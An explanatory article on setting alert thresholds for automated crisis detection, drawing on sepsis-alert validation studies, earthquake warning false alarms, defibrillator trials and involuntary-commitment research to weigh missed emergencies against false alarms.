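# Setting thresholds for automated crisis detection when both error types are costly

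## What an alert threshold decides

Automated crisis detection uses software to watch for emergencies and start a response when one seems to be under way. Hospitals use it to find patients who are getting worse, seismological agencies use it to warn people before earthquake shaking reaches them, and online platforms use it to find users who may be about to harm themselves. The response can be to page a medical team, send an alert to millions of phones, brake a train or message a relative.

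Most of these systems work in two steps. A detector turns incoming data into a score, which may be a probability, a total of points or a forecast of how hard the ground will shake. The system then acts if the score is at or above the alert threshold, and otherwise does nothing. People set the threshold and can move it without changing the detector. A lower threshold lets the system act on weaker evidence, so it catches more emergencies but also disturbs more people who were in no danger. Raising it has the opposite effects. Where to set it depends on how much harm each error does.

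### The four outcomes

Each case a system scores has one of four outcomes. In a true alarm, the system acts on a real emergency. In a false alarm, it acts when there is no emergency as its operators define one. In a missed emergency, there is a real emergency and the system does not act in time. In the fourth outcome, which is by far the most common, there is no emergency and the system does not act.

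A hypothetical chat service handles 1,000,000 conversations a week, of which 1,000 are real emergencies, so the base rate of emergencies is 0.1%. Its detector has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of real emergencies, and a specificity of 99%, meaning it leaves 99% of other conversations unflagged. Each week it flags 900 emergencies and misses 100. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 other conversations, which adds 9,990 false alarms and brings the total to 10,890 alarms. Precision (called positive predictive value in medicine) is the share of flagged conversations that are real emergencies. Here it is 900 divided by 10,890, or about 8%.

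If 1,000 out of a million conversations involve a crisis, a detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99% raises about eleven false alarms for every true one, because the 1% error rate applies to 999,000 conversations and the 90% success rate to only 1,000. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that sensitivity and specificity both start from the outcome, which nobody knows at the moment of decision. Precision, the share of alarms that are true, starts from the alarm, which is all the person receiving it has to go on.

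### How the base rate changes precision

Suppose the detector and the threshold stay the same, and emergencies become ten times rarer or ten times commoner.

| Per 1,000,000 conversations | 100 emergencies | 1,000 emergencies | 10,000 emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 90 | 900 | 9,000 |
| Missed emergencies | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 9,990 | 9,900 |
| Rightly left alone | 989,901 | 989,010 | 980,100 |
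| Precision | 0.9% | 8.3% | 47.6% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes across the columns, because nearly all conversations in each are ordinary. The number of true alarms rises enough to increase precision from under 1% to almost 50%.

A quicker way to calculate this uses the detector's likelihood ratio, the factor by which an alarm multiplies the odds of an emergency. The ratio is the sensitivity divided by the share of non-emergencies that the system flags, here 0.90 divided by 0.01, or 90. In the chat service the odds start at 1 to 999. An alarm raises them to 90 to 999, which is the same 8% probability.

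Real detectors of related risks have likelihood ratios far below 90. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, pooled 53 studies of algorithms that predict suicide or hospital-treated self-harm and found ratios between 6.5 and 9.9. They then calculated the precision that a ratio of 10 would give at different base rates. For suicide in the general population, at about one death per 10,000 people a year, precision was 0.1%. Among people who had left hospital after treatment for self-harm, it was 17% for suicide (base rate 2%) and 66% for further self-harm (base rate 16%). They concluded that such algorithms are too inaccurate either for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. Predicting what someone will do over the coming months is harder than recognizing a crisis in a current conversation, so the comparison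 with the chat service is loose. Still, with a ratio of 10, the service's precision would be about 1%.

The same effect can make a detector look better in testing than it will be in use. Researchers often test on samples chosen so that about half the people had the outcome. One study that Spittal and colleagues reviewed covered 600 children in emergency departments, 47% of whom had harmed themselves. The detector had a precision of 90% and a likelihood ratio of 10.4. Where one child in a hundred harms themselves, that ratio gives a precision of under 10%. Anyone offered a detector with high precision should ask what the base rate was in the test.

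A high base rate can also produce high precision at a threshold with fairly low specificity. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant. Of 894 women, 434 had cancer. With a threshold of 10%, the model flagged 578 women, of whom 414 had cancer. Its precision was therefore 72%, although its specificity was only 64%, compared with 99% for the chat detector.

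### Why overall accuracy is no guide

Overall accuracy is the share of all cases that a system classifies correctly. The chat detector classifies 989,910 of every million conversations correctly, or 99.0%. A system that never acts would classify 999,000 correctly, or 99.9%. Judged by accuracy alone, the service would do better with its detector switched off, even though it would then miss all 1,000 emergencies.

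Tornado forecasters ran into this problem in 1884. That spring, John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued tornado forecasts for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States, and reported that more than 95% were correct. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts the reply that the geologist G. K. Gilbert published two months later. Tornadoes occurred in only 51 of Finley's 2,803 cases, so always forecasting "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time, against Finley's 96.6%. Gilbert called it a "serious fallacy" to treat forecasts of "tornado" and "no tornado" as equally difficult when tornadoes were so rare.

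The four outcomes give a fairer picture of Finley's work. His forecasts caught 28 of the 51 tornadoes and missed 23, and 72 of his 100 tornado forecasts were false alarms. That is a sensitivity of 55% and a precision of 28% at a base rate below 2%, which is much better than guessing. The Army's General William Hazen nevertheless stopped the forecasts in 1887 because he believed they would eventually do more harm than the tornadoes themselves, according to the US National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*. In 1948, after a tornado wrecked 117 aircraft at Tinker Air Force Base in Oklahoma, the base's commander ordered that no such storm should come again without a forecast. Both generals were judging how much harm errors would do, and an accuracy figure would not have helped them do that.

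### Moving the threshold and improving the detector

Hospital data are the best source on how changing an alert threshold affects missed cases and false alarms. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* reports results for a machine-learning score that warns of deterioration in hospital patients. With the threshold at 93, sensitivity was 51.8% and precision 9.0%. With the threshold at 97, sensitivity fell to 38.6% and precision rose to 14.2%. For every 1,000 real deteriorations, raising the threshold therefore means that 132 more are missed and staff receive about 2,900 fewer false alarms, or 22 fewer for each extra miss. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, which the detector's statistics don't measure.

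A better detector improves the trade-off between missed emergencies and false alarms. On the same data, the older version of the score, eCARTv2, caught 37.4% of deteriorations at a precision of 8.2%, while the new version caught about as many at 14.2%. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* compared six scores over 362,926 hospital encounters, with thresholds chosen so that all six had the same sensitivity. Precision ranged from 6.3% for the Epic Deterioration Index to 17.3% for eCART, which means about 15 false alarms for each true one with the Epic index and fewer than five with eCART.

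Some false alarms would pass any threshold. The Japan Meteorological Agency warns the public when its system forecasts shaking of "lower 5" or above on a scale that ends at 7. On October 16, 2026, the system misread a magnitude 6.9 earthquake under Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula as magnitude 9.9 and forecast shaking of up to 7 in Japan. The strongest shaking recorded in Japan was 1, according to Xinhua's *Japan weather agency apologizes for mistakenly issuing "9.9-magnitude" earthquake warning* (2026). The warning disrupted train services before the agency cancelled it eight minutes later. Because the forecast was at the top of the scale, a stricter threshold would not have prevented the warning. The agency had to repair the detector by correcting a programming defect that let two linked calculations use different epicenters and a mistake made during a system update, as News On Japan reported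 in *Japan Meteorological Agency Fixes System After False M9.9 Earthquake Alert*.

A threshold can also go wrong when the score is poorly calibrated. A score is calibrated if people can read it as a probability, so that about 5% of cases scored 5% are emergencies. A detector can rank cases very well without being calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues observe that if someone divided all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100, the model would rank the women exactly as before, but even a woman at extremely high risk would fall below the threshold for advanced surgery. The real model underestimated risk too, but only mildly. There were 23% more cancers among the 894 women than its probabilities implied, so a surgeon who acted at a stated 10% was waiting for a somewhat higher risk.

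### Three fields, and when each learns the truth

Earthquake warning systems score an event that has already begun. The US Geological Survey (USGS) runs one called ShakeAlert on the West Coast. Its sensors pick up the fast first waves, which seldom do damage, and the system estimates the location, magnitude and shaking within seconds, before the slower, more destructive waves have spread far. If the estimate passes a threshold, partner organizations send alerts to phones, slow trains or close valves. It becomes clear almost at once whether the estimate was right. When an earthquake struck Sichuan in August 2026, a Chinese laboratory's network put it at magnitude 7.7 after five seconds, 6.4 after six and 3.9 by the seventeenth, as Global Times reported in *False alarm* (2026). The official figure was 4.7, but by then the first estimate had gone out to users as an alert.

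Hospitals in England assess a patient's condition with a standard score, NEWS2, which gives points for six routine measurements, including pulse, temperature and breathing rate (Royal College of Physicians, *The National Early Warning Score*). Under the college's *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017), a total of 5 or 6 calls for an urgent response from clinicians who can treat acutely ill patients, and a total of 7 or more calls for an urgent or emergency response from a team with critical care skills. Warning signs are often present about 24 hours before a patient dies or moves to intensive care, according to *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*. Staff therefore usually learn within hours or days how a case turned out. But treatment can make it hard to tell whether an alert was correct, because a patient whom the team rescues in time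 may look afterwards like a false alarm.

Online platforms score what people write. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult user name a friend or relative as a contact. If automated monitoring finds talk of self-harm that points to a serious safety concern, and trained reviewers agree, the contact receives a short notice that includes none of the conversation. OpenAI acknowledges that a notice may not always match what the person is going through. In many such cases the platform never finds out, because it cannot see what happens after the user closes the app. Missed emergencies are even harder to learn about, since no reviewer opens those conversations. Finley had a milder version of this problem, because more than 800 reporting stations could not cover the 18 districts, and a few of the 72 false alarms may have been tornadoes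 that nobody reported.

The time available also affects whether a system acts on a score directly or through a person. In September 2021, Metrolink, a commuter railroad in Southern California, began passing ShakeAlert messages to train crews on one of its lines, and the crews had to slow the trains themselves. According to Cal OES's *ShakeAlert® Earthquake Early Warning in Rail Systems* (2022), a new version began to slow or stop trains automatically in May 2022, because the railroad wanted to rule out human error and delay. Some hospitals have also automated this step. *Automated alert and activation of medical emergency team using early warning score* describes a system that calls the emergency team directly, instead of relying on staff to telephone, in the hope of an earlier response.

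People can check such a system's work only after it has acted. On December 4, 2025, ShakeAlert warned of a nonexistent magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) traces the error to false readings from five seismometers. Staff on round-the-clock duty reviewed the data after the alert went out and removed the event from the agency's web pages, according to FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website*. OpenAI has people review cases before it acts and aims to have them finish within an hour, which would be far too slow for stopping a train in an earthquake. If the invented chat service did the same, staff would review its 10,890 weekly flags, and only the cases they confirmed would reach a relative.

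## Defining the emergency, the action and the unit counted

The chat service's 90% sensitivity and 8% precision mean little until its operators decide what counts as an emergency, how soon a flag must come to be useful, whether to count conversations or users, and what happens after a flag. Changing any of these decisions changes the error rates, even with the same detector and threshold.

The best-documented case is the Epic Sepsis Model, an alert that hundreds of US hospitals use. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's own organs, and patients are more likely to survive if treatment starts early. The medical records company Epic Systems built the model, which gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Karandeep Singh of the University of Michigan explains the score as the percentage chance that the patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours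 (quoted in Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*).

### Three tests of one model

In 2021 Singh and colleagues published an independent test covering 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan's own medical center. Fierce Healthcare reported that, with a threshold of 6, the model had a sensitivity of 33% and a precision of 12%, and raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalizations. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) applied the same threshold to 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston and found a sensitivity of 14.7% and a precision of 7.6%. *Epic Sepsis Model Inpatient Predictive Analytic Tool* (Cull, Brevetta and colleagues, 2023) reported far better results at a hospital in South Carolina, with a sensitivity of 86.0% and a precision of 33.8%. It set the threshold at 5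 and used diagnosis codes to decide who had sepsis.

The lower threshold probably explains little of the gap between Michigan and South Carolina, because the alert went off for similar shares of patients without sepsis, 17% in Michigan and 19% in South Carolina. The base rate explains more, since 6.6% of patients in Michigan had sepsis, compared with 10.2% in South Carolina. With Michigan's base rate, South Carolina's sensitivity and specificity would have given a precision of about 24%. Differences in how the researchers defined sepsis, which alerts they counted and what kind of patients each hospital treats would have to account for roughly half the gap in precision and nearly all of the gap in sensitivity.

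### Alerts that come too late

Timing has a very large effect. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues studied 77,582 hospitalizations at the same Michigan hospital and varied only which alerts counted. Ostermayer and colleagues also calculated their results two ways.

| Alerts counted (threshold 6 throughout) | Sensitivity | Precision |
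|---|---|---|
| Michigan: any alert before discharge | 79% | 16% |
| Michigan: alerts before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 38% | 8% |
| Michigan: alerts that also came before staff began testing or treatment | 20% | 5% |
| Houston: any alert during the stay | 41.5% | 31.4% |
| Houston: alerts with sepsis in the next six hours | 14.7% | 7.6% |

In Michigan, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test for signs of organ stress) before the patient met the formal criteria in 84.8% of sepsis cases. The model's inputs include antibiotic orders, so its score can rise because a doctor already suspects sepsis. Of the alerts that came before any such order, 5% were correct, which is about what staff would have achieved by picking patients at random, given the base rate of 4.9%.

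Part of this drop occurs because less information is available about a patient early in a stay. To check this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored staff's orders. They compared it with Epic's model using the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. When they counted only scores from before testing or treatment, the simple model's AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 and Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47.

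Late alerts may also have made the South Carolina results look better than they were. An alert there multiplied the odds of sepsis by about 4.5. In Michigan, the factor was about 3.7 when all alerts were counted, but only 1.7 when only alerts before onset were counted. A diagnosis code shows that a patient had sepsis at some point in the stay, but it can't show on its own whether the alert came first.

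In Houston, 7,183 visits produced an alert. Of those patients, 2,253 had sepsis at some time during their stay, but only 550 developed it within six hours after the alert. The resulting precision of 7.6%, though low, is roughly what a hospital should expect if it acts on a 6% chance of sepsis in the next six hours. The sensitivity of 14.7% is generous, because Ostermayer and colleagues counted 1,703 patients as not having sepsis on the grounds that their alert came after onset or more than six hours before it. If a badly timed alert counts as a miss, the model caught 550 of 5,433 cases, or 10%. The median lead time, from alert to onset, was zero.

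An alert that comes before the official onset can still be late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of real cases and chose when to start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, the definition most researchers use. An alert three hours before onset would have reached them about four hours after they wanted to act. The definition of a correct alert should therefore include a minimum lead time, which responders should set according to how long they need.

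### What counts as sepsis

Epic trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and dated each case from the moment a clinician intervened. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explains that the model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians had recognized, at the time they recognized it, although clinicians miss some cases. Tech Brew (2021) quotes him as saying that the model is "essentially trying to predict what physicians are already doing."

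Billing and diagnosis codes also depend on how carefully each hospital fills them in. *Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance* compared the codes with patients' full charts at ten German hospitals. The codes captured only 27% to 38% of the sepsis cases that reviewers found in the charts, depending on the definition of sepsis. The figure ranged from 11% to 59% across hospitals.

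Clinical definitions avoid this problem but differ from one another. Epic released a second version of the model in 2022. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran it silently on 198,494 hospital visits. They judged the same scores by three standard definitions, with the threshold set to balance sensitivity and specificity.

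| Definition and main use | Patients with sepsis | Precision | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 (research) | 2.9% | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 (hospital quality reporting) | 1.2% | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event (public health surveillance) | 2.0% | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The model's precision was highest under Sepsis-3, the definition it was trained on. But Sepsis-3 depends partly on what staff did. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that it includes only patients for whom someone eventually ordered cultures and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody suspected counts as healthy, and an alert on that patient would count as a false alarm.

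### Patients or scores

The model may score a patient hundreds of times in one stay, so the results depend on whether researchers count patients or scores. In the 2021 Michigan test, staff who checked each patient only at the first alert would have seen about eight patients for every one with sepsis. If they had responded every time the score passed 6, and counted only sepsis in the following four hours, they would have needed 109 checks per case, according to Healthcare Innovation. Some of that difference comes from the shorter window and the rest from counting scores instead of patients.

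*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared the two ways of counting on version 2 at three Boston-area hospitals. At a threshold of 25, counting patients gave six false alerts for each true one, and assessing the scores hour by hour gave 24. The AUC was 0.86 by patient and 0.62 by hour.

Counting patients arguably makes a sepsis model look more accurate than it is. For each patient with sepsis, one evaluation used the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignored any false alerts earlier in the stay. For everyone else, it used the highest score of the whole stay, but half of those stays lasted less than five hours, which left little time for a false alert.

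The unit counted should follow from the action. A hospital should count patients if an alert puts each patient on a watch list once, and interruptions if every alert interrupts a nurse. Many hospitals mute repeat alerts for some hours to spare their staff, which also changes the error rates. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alerts had silenced later ones that would have been correct. Wong and colleagues recommend muting because it greatly reduced the number of alerts at their four sites. A hospital that wants to mute repeat alerts should test the model with the mute switched on.

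### Epic's reply and the second version

Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic objected to the Michigan test, arguing that each health system has to set thresholds for each type of user. Epic said a threshold of 6 suited a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, but attending physicians and nurses needed a higher one.

Later research supports Epic on the need for local thresholds. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals in which the model's first version did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses. When Wong and colleagues tested version 2, they calculated the threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each of four health systems. It was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia,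 so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get a very different result.

Changing the threshold would not have fixed the first version at Michigan, however. The hospital's operations committee had chosen a threshold of 6, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but caught fewer than the 33% of cases detected at 6. Singh replied to Epic that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis, and that Epic's analysis was not wrong on its own terms. But if the aim is to warn staff before they suspect sepsis, moving the threshold can't help much when the score ranks patients no better than chance at that stage.

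Epic also argued that the model is meant to find cases that are hard to recognize. Contagion's *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Tool Raises Questions About Proprietary Tools* (2021) reports Epic's claim that the Michigan data showed 183 such cases, which were patients with sepsis who had an alert and had not received antibiotics by three hours after onset. If only these cases count as emergencies, the model's precision was 2.6% (183 of 6,971 alerts). Of the 1,709 sepsis patients without an alert, 60% received timely antibiotics, which leaves about 680 who had neither an alert nor timely antibiotics. The model therefore flagged about one in five of the sepsis patients whom staff treated late.

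The best evidence for the first version is a fall in deaths. After the South Carolina hospital switched on its alerts, mortality fell from 24.3% to 15.9% among patients who had reached the threshold and had not yet received suitable antibiotics. But this was a before-and-after comparison at one hospital. Dutta and colleagues warn that greater awareness of sepsis may have led staff to diagnose milder cases, which would lower the death rate even if the alerts saved nobody.

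Version 2 is better. Hospitals can train it on their own patients, and all four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues had done so. Across 227,091 hospital encounters, its precision at 60% sensitivity was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for version 1. Correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. Dutta and colleagues found that the model kept its accuracy under Sepsis-3 when they counted only scores from before antibiotics or blood cultures, but its AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test.

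The 60% figure excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour. Wong and colleagues left them out because Version 2 is unreliable in that hour if there is no blood count yet. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, sensitivity there was about 42%.

### A specification for the chat service

The chat service needs to make the same choices before its error rates mean anything. A short specification could look like this.

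| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Emergency | The user is likely to attempt suicide or serious self-harm within 24 hours unless someone helps |
| Label | Two clinicians read the whole conversation separately, without seeing the score or what staff did, and a third settles disagreements |
| Unit | One conversation, counted once however many of its messages reach the threshold |
| In time | The flag goes up within five minutes of the first message that shows the danger, and before anyone has started to respond |
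| Action | A trained reviewer reads the conversation within an hour |

The definition covers the danger at the time of the conversation, so a case still counts as a real emergency if a relative reaches the user in time. The specification applies only to sending a conversation to a reviewer. If the service also referred "credible and imminent" threats to the police, it would need a separate definition and threshold for those referrals.

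Counting users instead of conversations would give different results. Suppose the week's 1,000 emergency conversations come from 500 users with two each, and the other 999,000 come from 333,000 users with three each. If the detector's errors are independent, it flags 99% of the users in danger at least once, because it misses a user only when it misses both conversations. It also wrongly flags about 9,890 other users. Sensitivity rises from 90% to 99% and precision falls from 8.3% to 4.8%, although the detector has flagged the same conversations. Real errors would not be independent, because a detector that misses someone's way of writing once will probably miss it again. The true sensitivity per user would therefore be lower than 99%.

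A label that records what staff did is a sign of a bad specification. If "emergency" means "a reviewer contacted a relative", a detector trained on that label will learn the reviewers' habits, including their mistakes. Emergencies that no reviewer opened will count as ordinary conversations. The base rate will also seem to fall in weeks when reviewers are too busy to contact as many relatives.

Another problem is that correct alerts tend to come after the service has already responded. Suppose the service automatically shows a crisis line number when a user mentions suicide, and the user replies, "Thanks, I'll call them." A detector that reacts to this reply will seem very accurate but find only people who have already been offered help. The operators can test for this by cutting off each conversation after the first offer of help, running the detector again, and measuring how far its sensitivity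 falls.

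## Estimating the cost of each error

The specification defines which of the chat service's flags are errors, but not how much each kind of error matters. To compare them, the operators need a cost ratio, which is the benefit of acting on a real emergency divided by the harm of acting on a false one. A ratio of 19 means that one timely response does as much good as 19 false alarms do harm. Calculating the threshold from the ratio is simple arithmetic, so most of the difficulty is in estimating the ratio.

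### What to count

The cost of missing an emergency is the harm that a response would have prevented. Suppose that 100 users are in a real crisis, that 10 of them would attempt suicide if nobody responded, and that messaging a friend of each user would prevent two of those attempts. The cost of missing all 100 users is then two attempts. Operators who count all ten will overestimate the cost of a miss by a factor of five and set the threshold too low. They should also subtract any harm the response does to people in real danger, who may find it frightening or humiliating.

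A false alarm harms the person it concerns, takes up responders' time and may make people less willing to trust the next alarm. Even small harms can add up. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, at an annual cost of $2.7 billion, or less than $12 per person-hour.

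The cost of a false alarm includes the work responders would otherwise have done in that time. Humberside Police in northern England used to send officers to an average of 1,566 incidents a month involving mental health, missing persons or concern for someone's welfare. According to the College of Policing, the force worried that this left it less able to respond to crimes and to other people whose lives were at risk. If a false alarm delays help for a real emergency elsewhere, its cost includes some of the same harm as a missed crisis.

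### Why borderline cases matter most

Moving a threshold changes the outcome only for cases that score close to it, and these cases can differ considerably from the rest. With the hospital score eCARTv5 set to a threshold of 93, 9% of alarms were for patients who did deteriorate. Of the alarms that disappear when the threshold rises to 97, only about 4% were.

People who score just above the threshold may gain less from a response than people with very high scores. They may recover without help, or staff may have time to notice the problem, while someone with a very high score may be close to death. The average benefit across all true alarms would then overstate what the hospital loses by raising the threshold. The best evidence comes from studies that compare what happens to similar people under different thresholds.

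### A randomized trial of thresholds

An implanted defibrillator monitors a patient's heartbeat and acts automatically when the heart beats too fast for too long. It can restore a normal rhythm by pacing, which is a burst of rapid pulses, or by giving an electric shock. Its alert threshold consists of a heart rate and a duration. A false alarm occurs when it treats a fast rhythm that is not the dangerous kind.

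The MADIT-RIT trial, which Arthur Moss and colleagues published in 2012, randomly assigned 1,500 patients to one of three defibrillator settings. Under the conventional setting, the device treated heart rates of 170 to 199 beats a minute after 2.5 seconds and rates of 200 or more after one second. Under the high-rate setting, it treated only rates of 200 or more. Under the delayed setting, it also started at 170 but waited 60 seconds before treating rates below 200 and 12 seconds before treating most of the faster ones.

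*Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* reports that, after an average of 1.4 years, patients with the high-rate setting had a 79% lower rate of false alarms and a 55% lower death rate than those with the conventional one. The trial was too small to measure the reduction in deaths precisely, and it could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 76%. Deaths were 44% lower with the delayed setting, but that difference could have been due to chance.

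The stricter settings also reduced the number of *correct* treatments, yet patients did no worse. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) interprets this as a sign that many of the slower dangerous rhythms end on their own. It also suggests that pacing, as well as shocks, may harm patients, but it treats the fall in deaths as a hypothesis for further study. Anyone who had counted each missed arrhythmia as a death would have chosen the conventional setting, which had the most deaths in this trial.

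Other evidence supports the same conclusion. In a second randomized trial, ADVANCE III, devices that waited for more fast heartbeats before acting gave fewer unnecessary shocks, and patients did not faint more often. *The Defibrillation Conundrum* describes a registry of more than 500 patients whose devices acted only above 220 beats a minute. The registry's researchers attributed no deaths to that setting, but they had no comparison group, so they could not tell whether 220 was better than 200.

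### Involuntary hospitalization when doctors disagree

Researchers can't easily randomize who is held in a psychiatric hospital against their will, so *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) uses a natural experiment in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone there reports that a person is a danger to themselves or others because of mental illness, an emergency department doctor decides whether to hold the person for up to five days. Each doctor takes the most urgent case on the list when they become free, so which doctor a patient sees is largely a matter of chance.

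Doctors differ a lot in how readily they hospitalize people. A doctor at the 5th percentile hospitalized 64% of patients, and one at the 95th hospitalized 93%. Emanuel and colleagues used these differences to estimate how hospitalization affects "judgment call" patients, whom some doctors would hospitalize and others would release. Judgment calls made up about 43% of the 16,630 evaluations they studied, all of which were first-time evaluations of adults under 65.

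| Judgment-call patients, within three months | If released | If hospitalized |
|---|---|---|
| Died by suicide or overdose | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| Charged with a violent crime | 3.3% | 5.9% |

Hospitalization therefore roughly doubled the harms it was supposed to prevent. It may have done so partly by disrupting people's lives. Earnings fell by $1,128 in the following quarter, and shelter use rose among people who had not recently used a homeless shelter. Hospitalized patients were no more likely than the others to use outpatient care afterwards. A typical stay also cost about $8,375.

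The estimates are imprecise. The increase in deaths could be from about 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points. When Emanuel and colleagues measured doctors' tendencies in two other ways, the estimated increase in deaths shrank to 0.5 or 0.6 points and could have been due to chance. The estimated increase in violent crime charges was more robust to these changes.

The New York Fed study compared groups of patients who had seen stricter or more lenient doctors, so it can't identify which individuals were judgment calls. The writer Freddie deBoer, in *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, describes the judgment calls as patients on whom two doctors had reached opposite conclusions, but the study didn't require two opinions on any patient.

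A better reason for caution is that Allegheny County's doctors hospitalized 78% of the people they evaluated. With a threshold that low, borderline patients are probably less ill than those in a county that hospitalized 40%, where hospitalizing them might help. The study also can't measure the effect of hospitalization on patients whom every doctor would admit.

The Allegheny County estimates do not provide a cost ratio either, because they measure the combined effect of hospitalization on everyone near the threshold. Perhaps few of these patients were in real danger, or perhaps hospitalization did not help those who were. Either way, if the estimates are right, the county would reduce harm by hospitalizing fewer borderline patients.

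### When the responders are police

A police visit can lead to a psychiatric hold. In Allegheny County, police started 22.5% of the evaluations, and they can bring someone in without asking the county official who screens reports from families.

A visit can also end in a shooting. *Mental and behavioral health characteristics among individuals injuriously shot by police* (Ward, Fix and colleagues, 2025) identifies, from news reports and other public records, 2,454 people whom US police shot and injured or killed between 2015 and 2020 in encounters that involved mental illness or substance use. Of these, 67% died. Police had been responding to a suicidal or behavioral crisis in 563 cases and making a wellbeing check in another 91, a total of about 109 people a year. Most of the 2,454 had reportedly threatened or attacked someone else, but 245 had shown only signs of self-harm. A clinician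 or other civilian responder was present in 21 cases.

A chatbot referral would send police through a dispatcher, which may affect the risk of death. *National Burden of Injury and Deaths From Shootings by Police* (2024) found that, among people whom police shot, the odds of dying were 46% higher after a dispatched response than after an encounter that officers started. But dispatchers may simply send police to more dangerous situations.

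None of these figures gives the risk per visit, because they count shootings but not the visits that ended peacefully. Visits are common. *The role of police in conducting wellness checks* (Pearce and Simpson, 2022) reports 1,114 checks by one mid-size police agency in western Canada in a single year. The risk of a shooting on any one visit is probably very small, but an automated system can generate many visits. Suppose the chat service sent police to all 9,990 conversations it wrongly flags each week, and one visit in 100,000 ended in a shooting. Police would then shoot about five people a year who had not been in an emergency.

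Keeping the police away has drawbacks too. Humberside began testing a policy called Right Care, Right Person in 2021, and other English forces later adopted it. Under the policy, officers go to mental health incidents only to investigate a crime or when there is a real and immediate risk of death or serious harm. The analysis behind it found that 45% of police attendances at such incidents had involved neither a crime nor an immediate threat of serious injury, according to Community Care's *AMHPs voice safety concerns over police withdrawal from mental health incidents*.

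A coroner's report, *Sophie Cotton (Durham Constabulary)* (2025), describes what can happen when police apply this threshold badly. Police refused three times to make a welfare check, even though a relative had told them there was a real and immediate risk to life. They referred the family to mental health services, which had no power to enter a locked home. The family eventually forced their way in and found Cotton dead. One case can't show how often the policy leads to deaths, but this one shows that a referral can't always replace a police visit.

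### Whether false alarms make people ignore warnings

People may stop responding to alarms after too many false ones, which is called the "cry wolf" effect. If this effect is real, each false alarm also harms people in later emergencies.

The strongest evidence that false alarms make later warnings less effective comes from tornadoes. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004, adjusting for other differences between them. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in places where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, a fairly typical difference between places, was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

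*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed residents of the southeastern United States about how they responded to tornado warnings. The share of warnings in a county that were false alarms did not predict whether residents took shelter, and it did not correlate with the share they thought were false. Residents who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take protective action.

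These results are hard to reconcile but do not strictly contradict each other. Deaths are a better measure than what people say they do, and a few people ignoring warnings could raise the death toll without showing up in a survey. But places with many false alarms may also have storms that are harder to forecast, and those storms could be deadlier even if false alarms don't lead anyone to ignore warnings. It is also not obvious how false alarms would change residents' behavior if residents don't know how often their local warnings are false.

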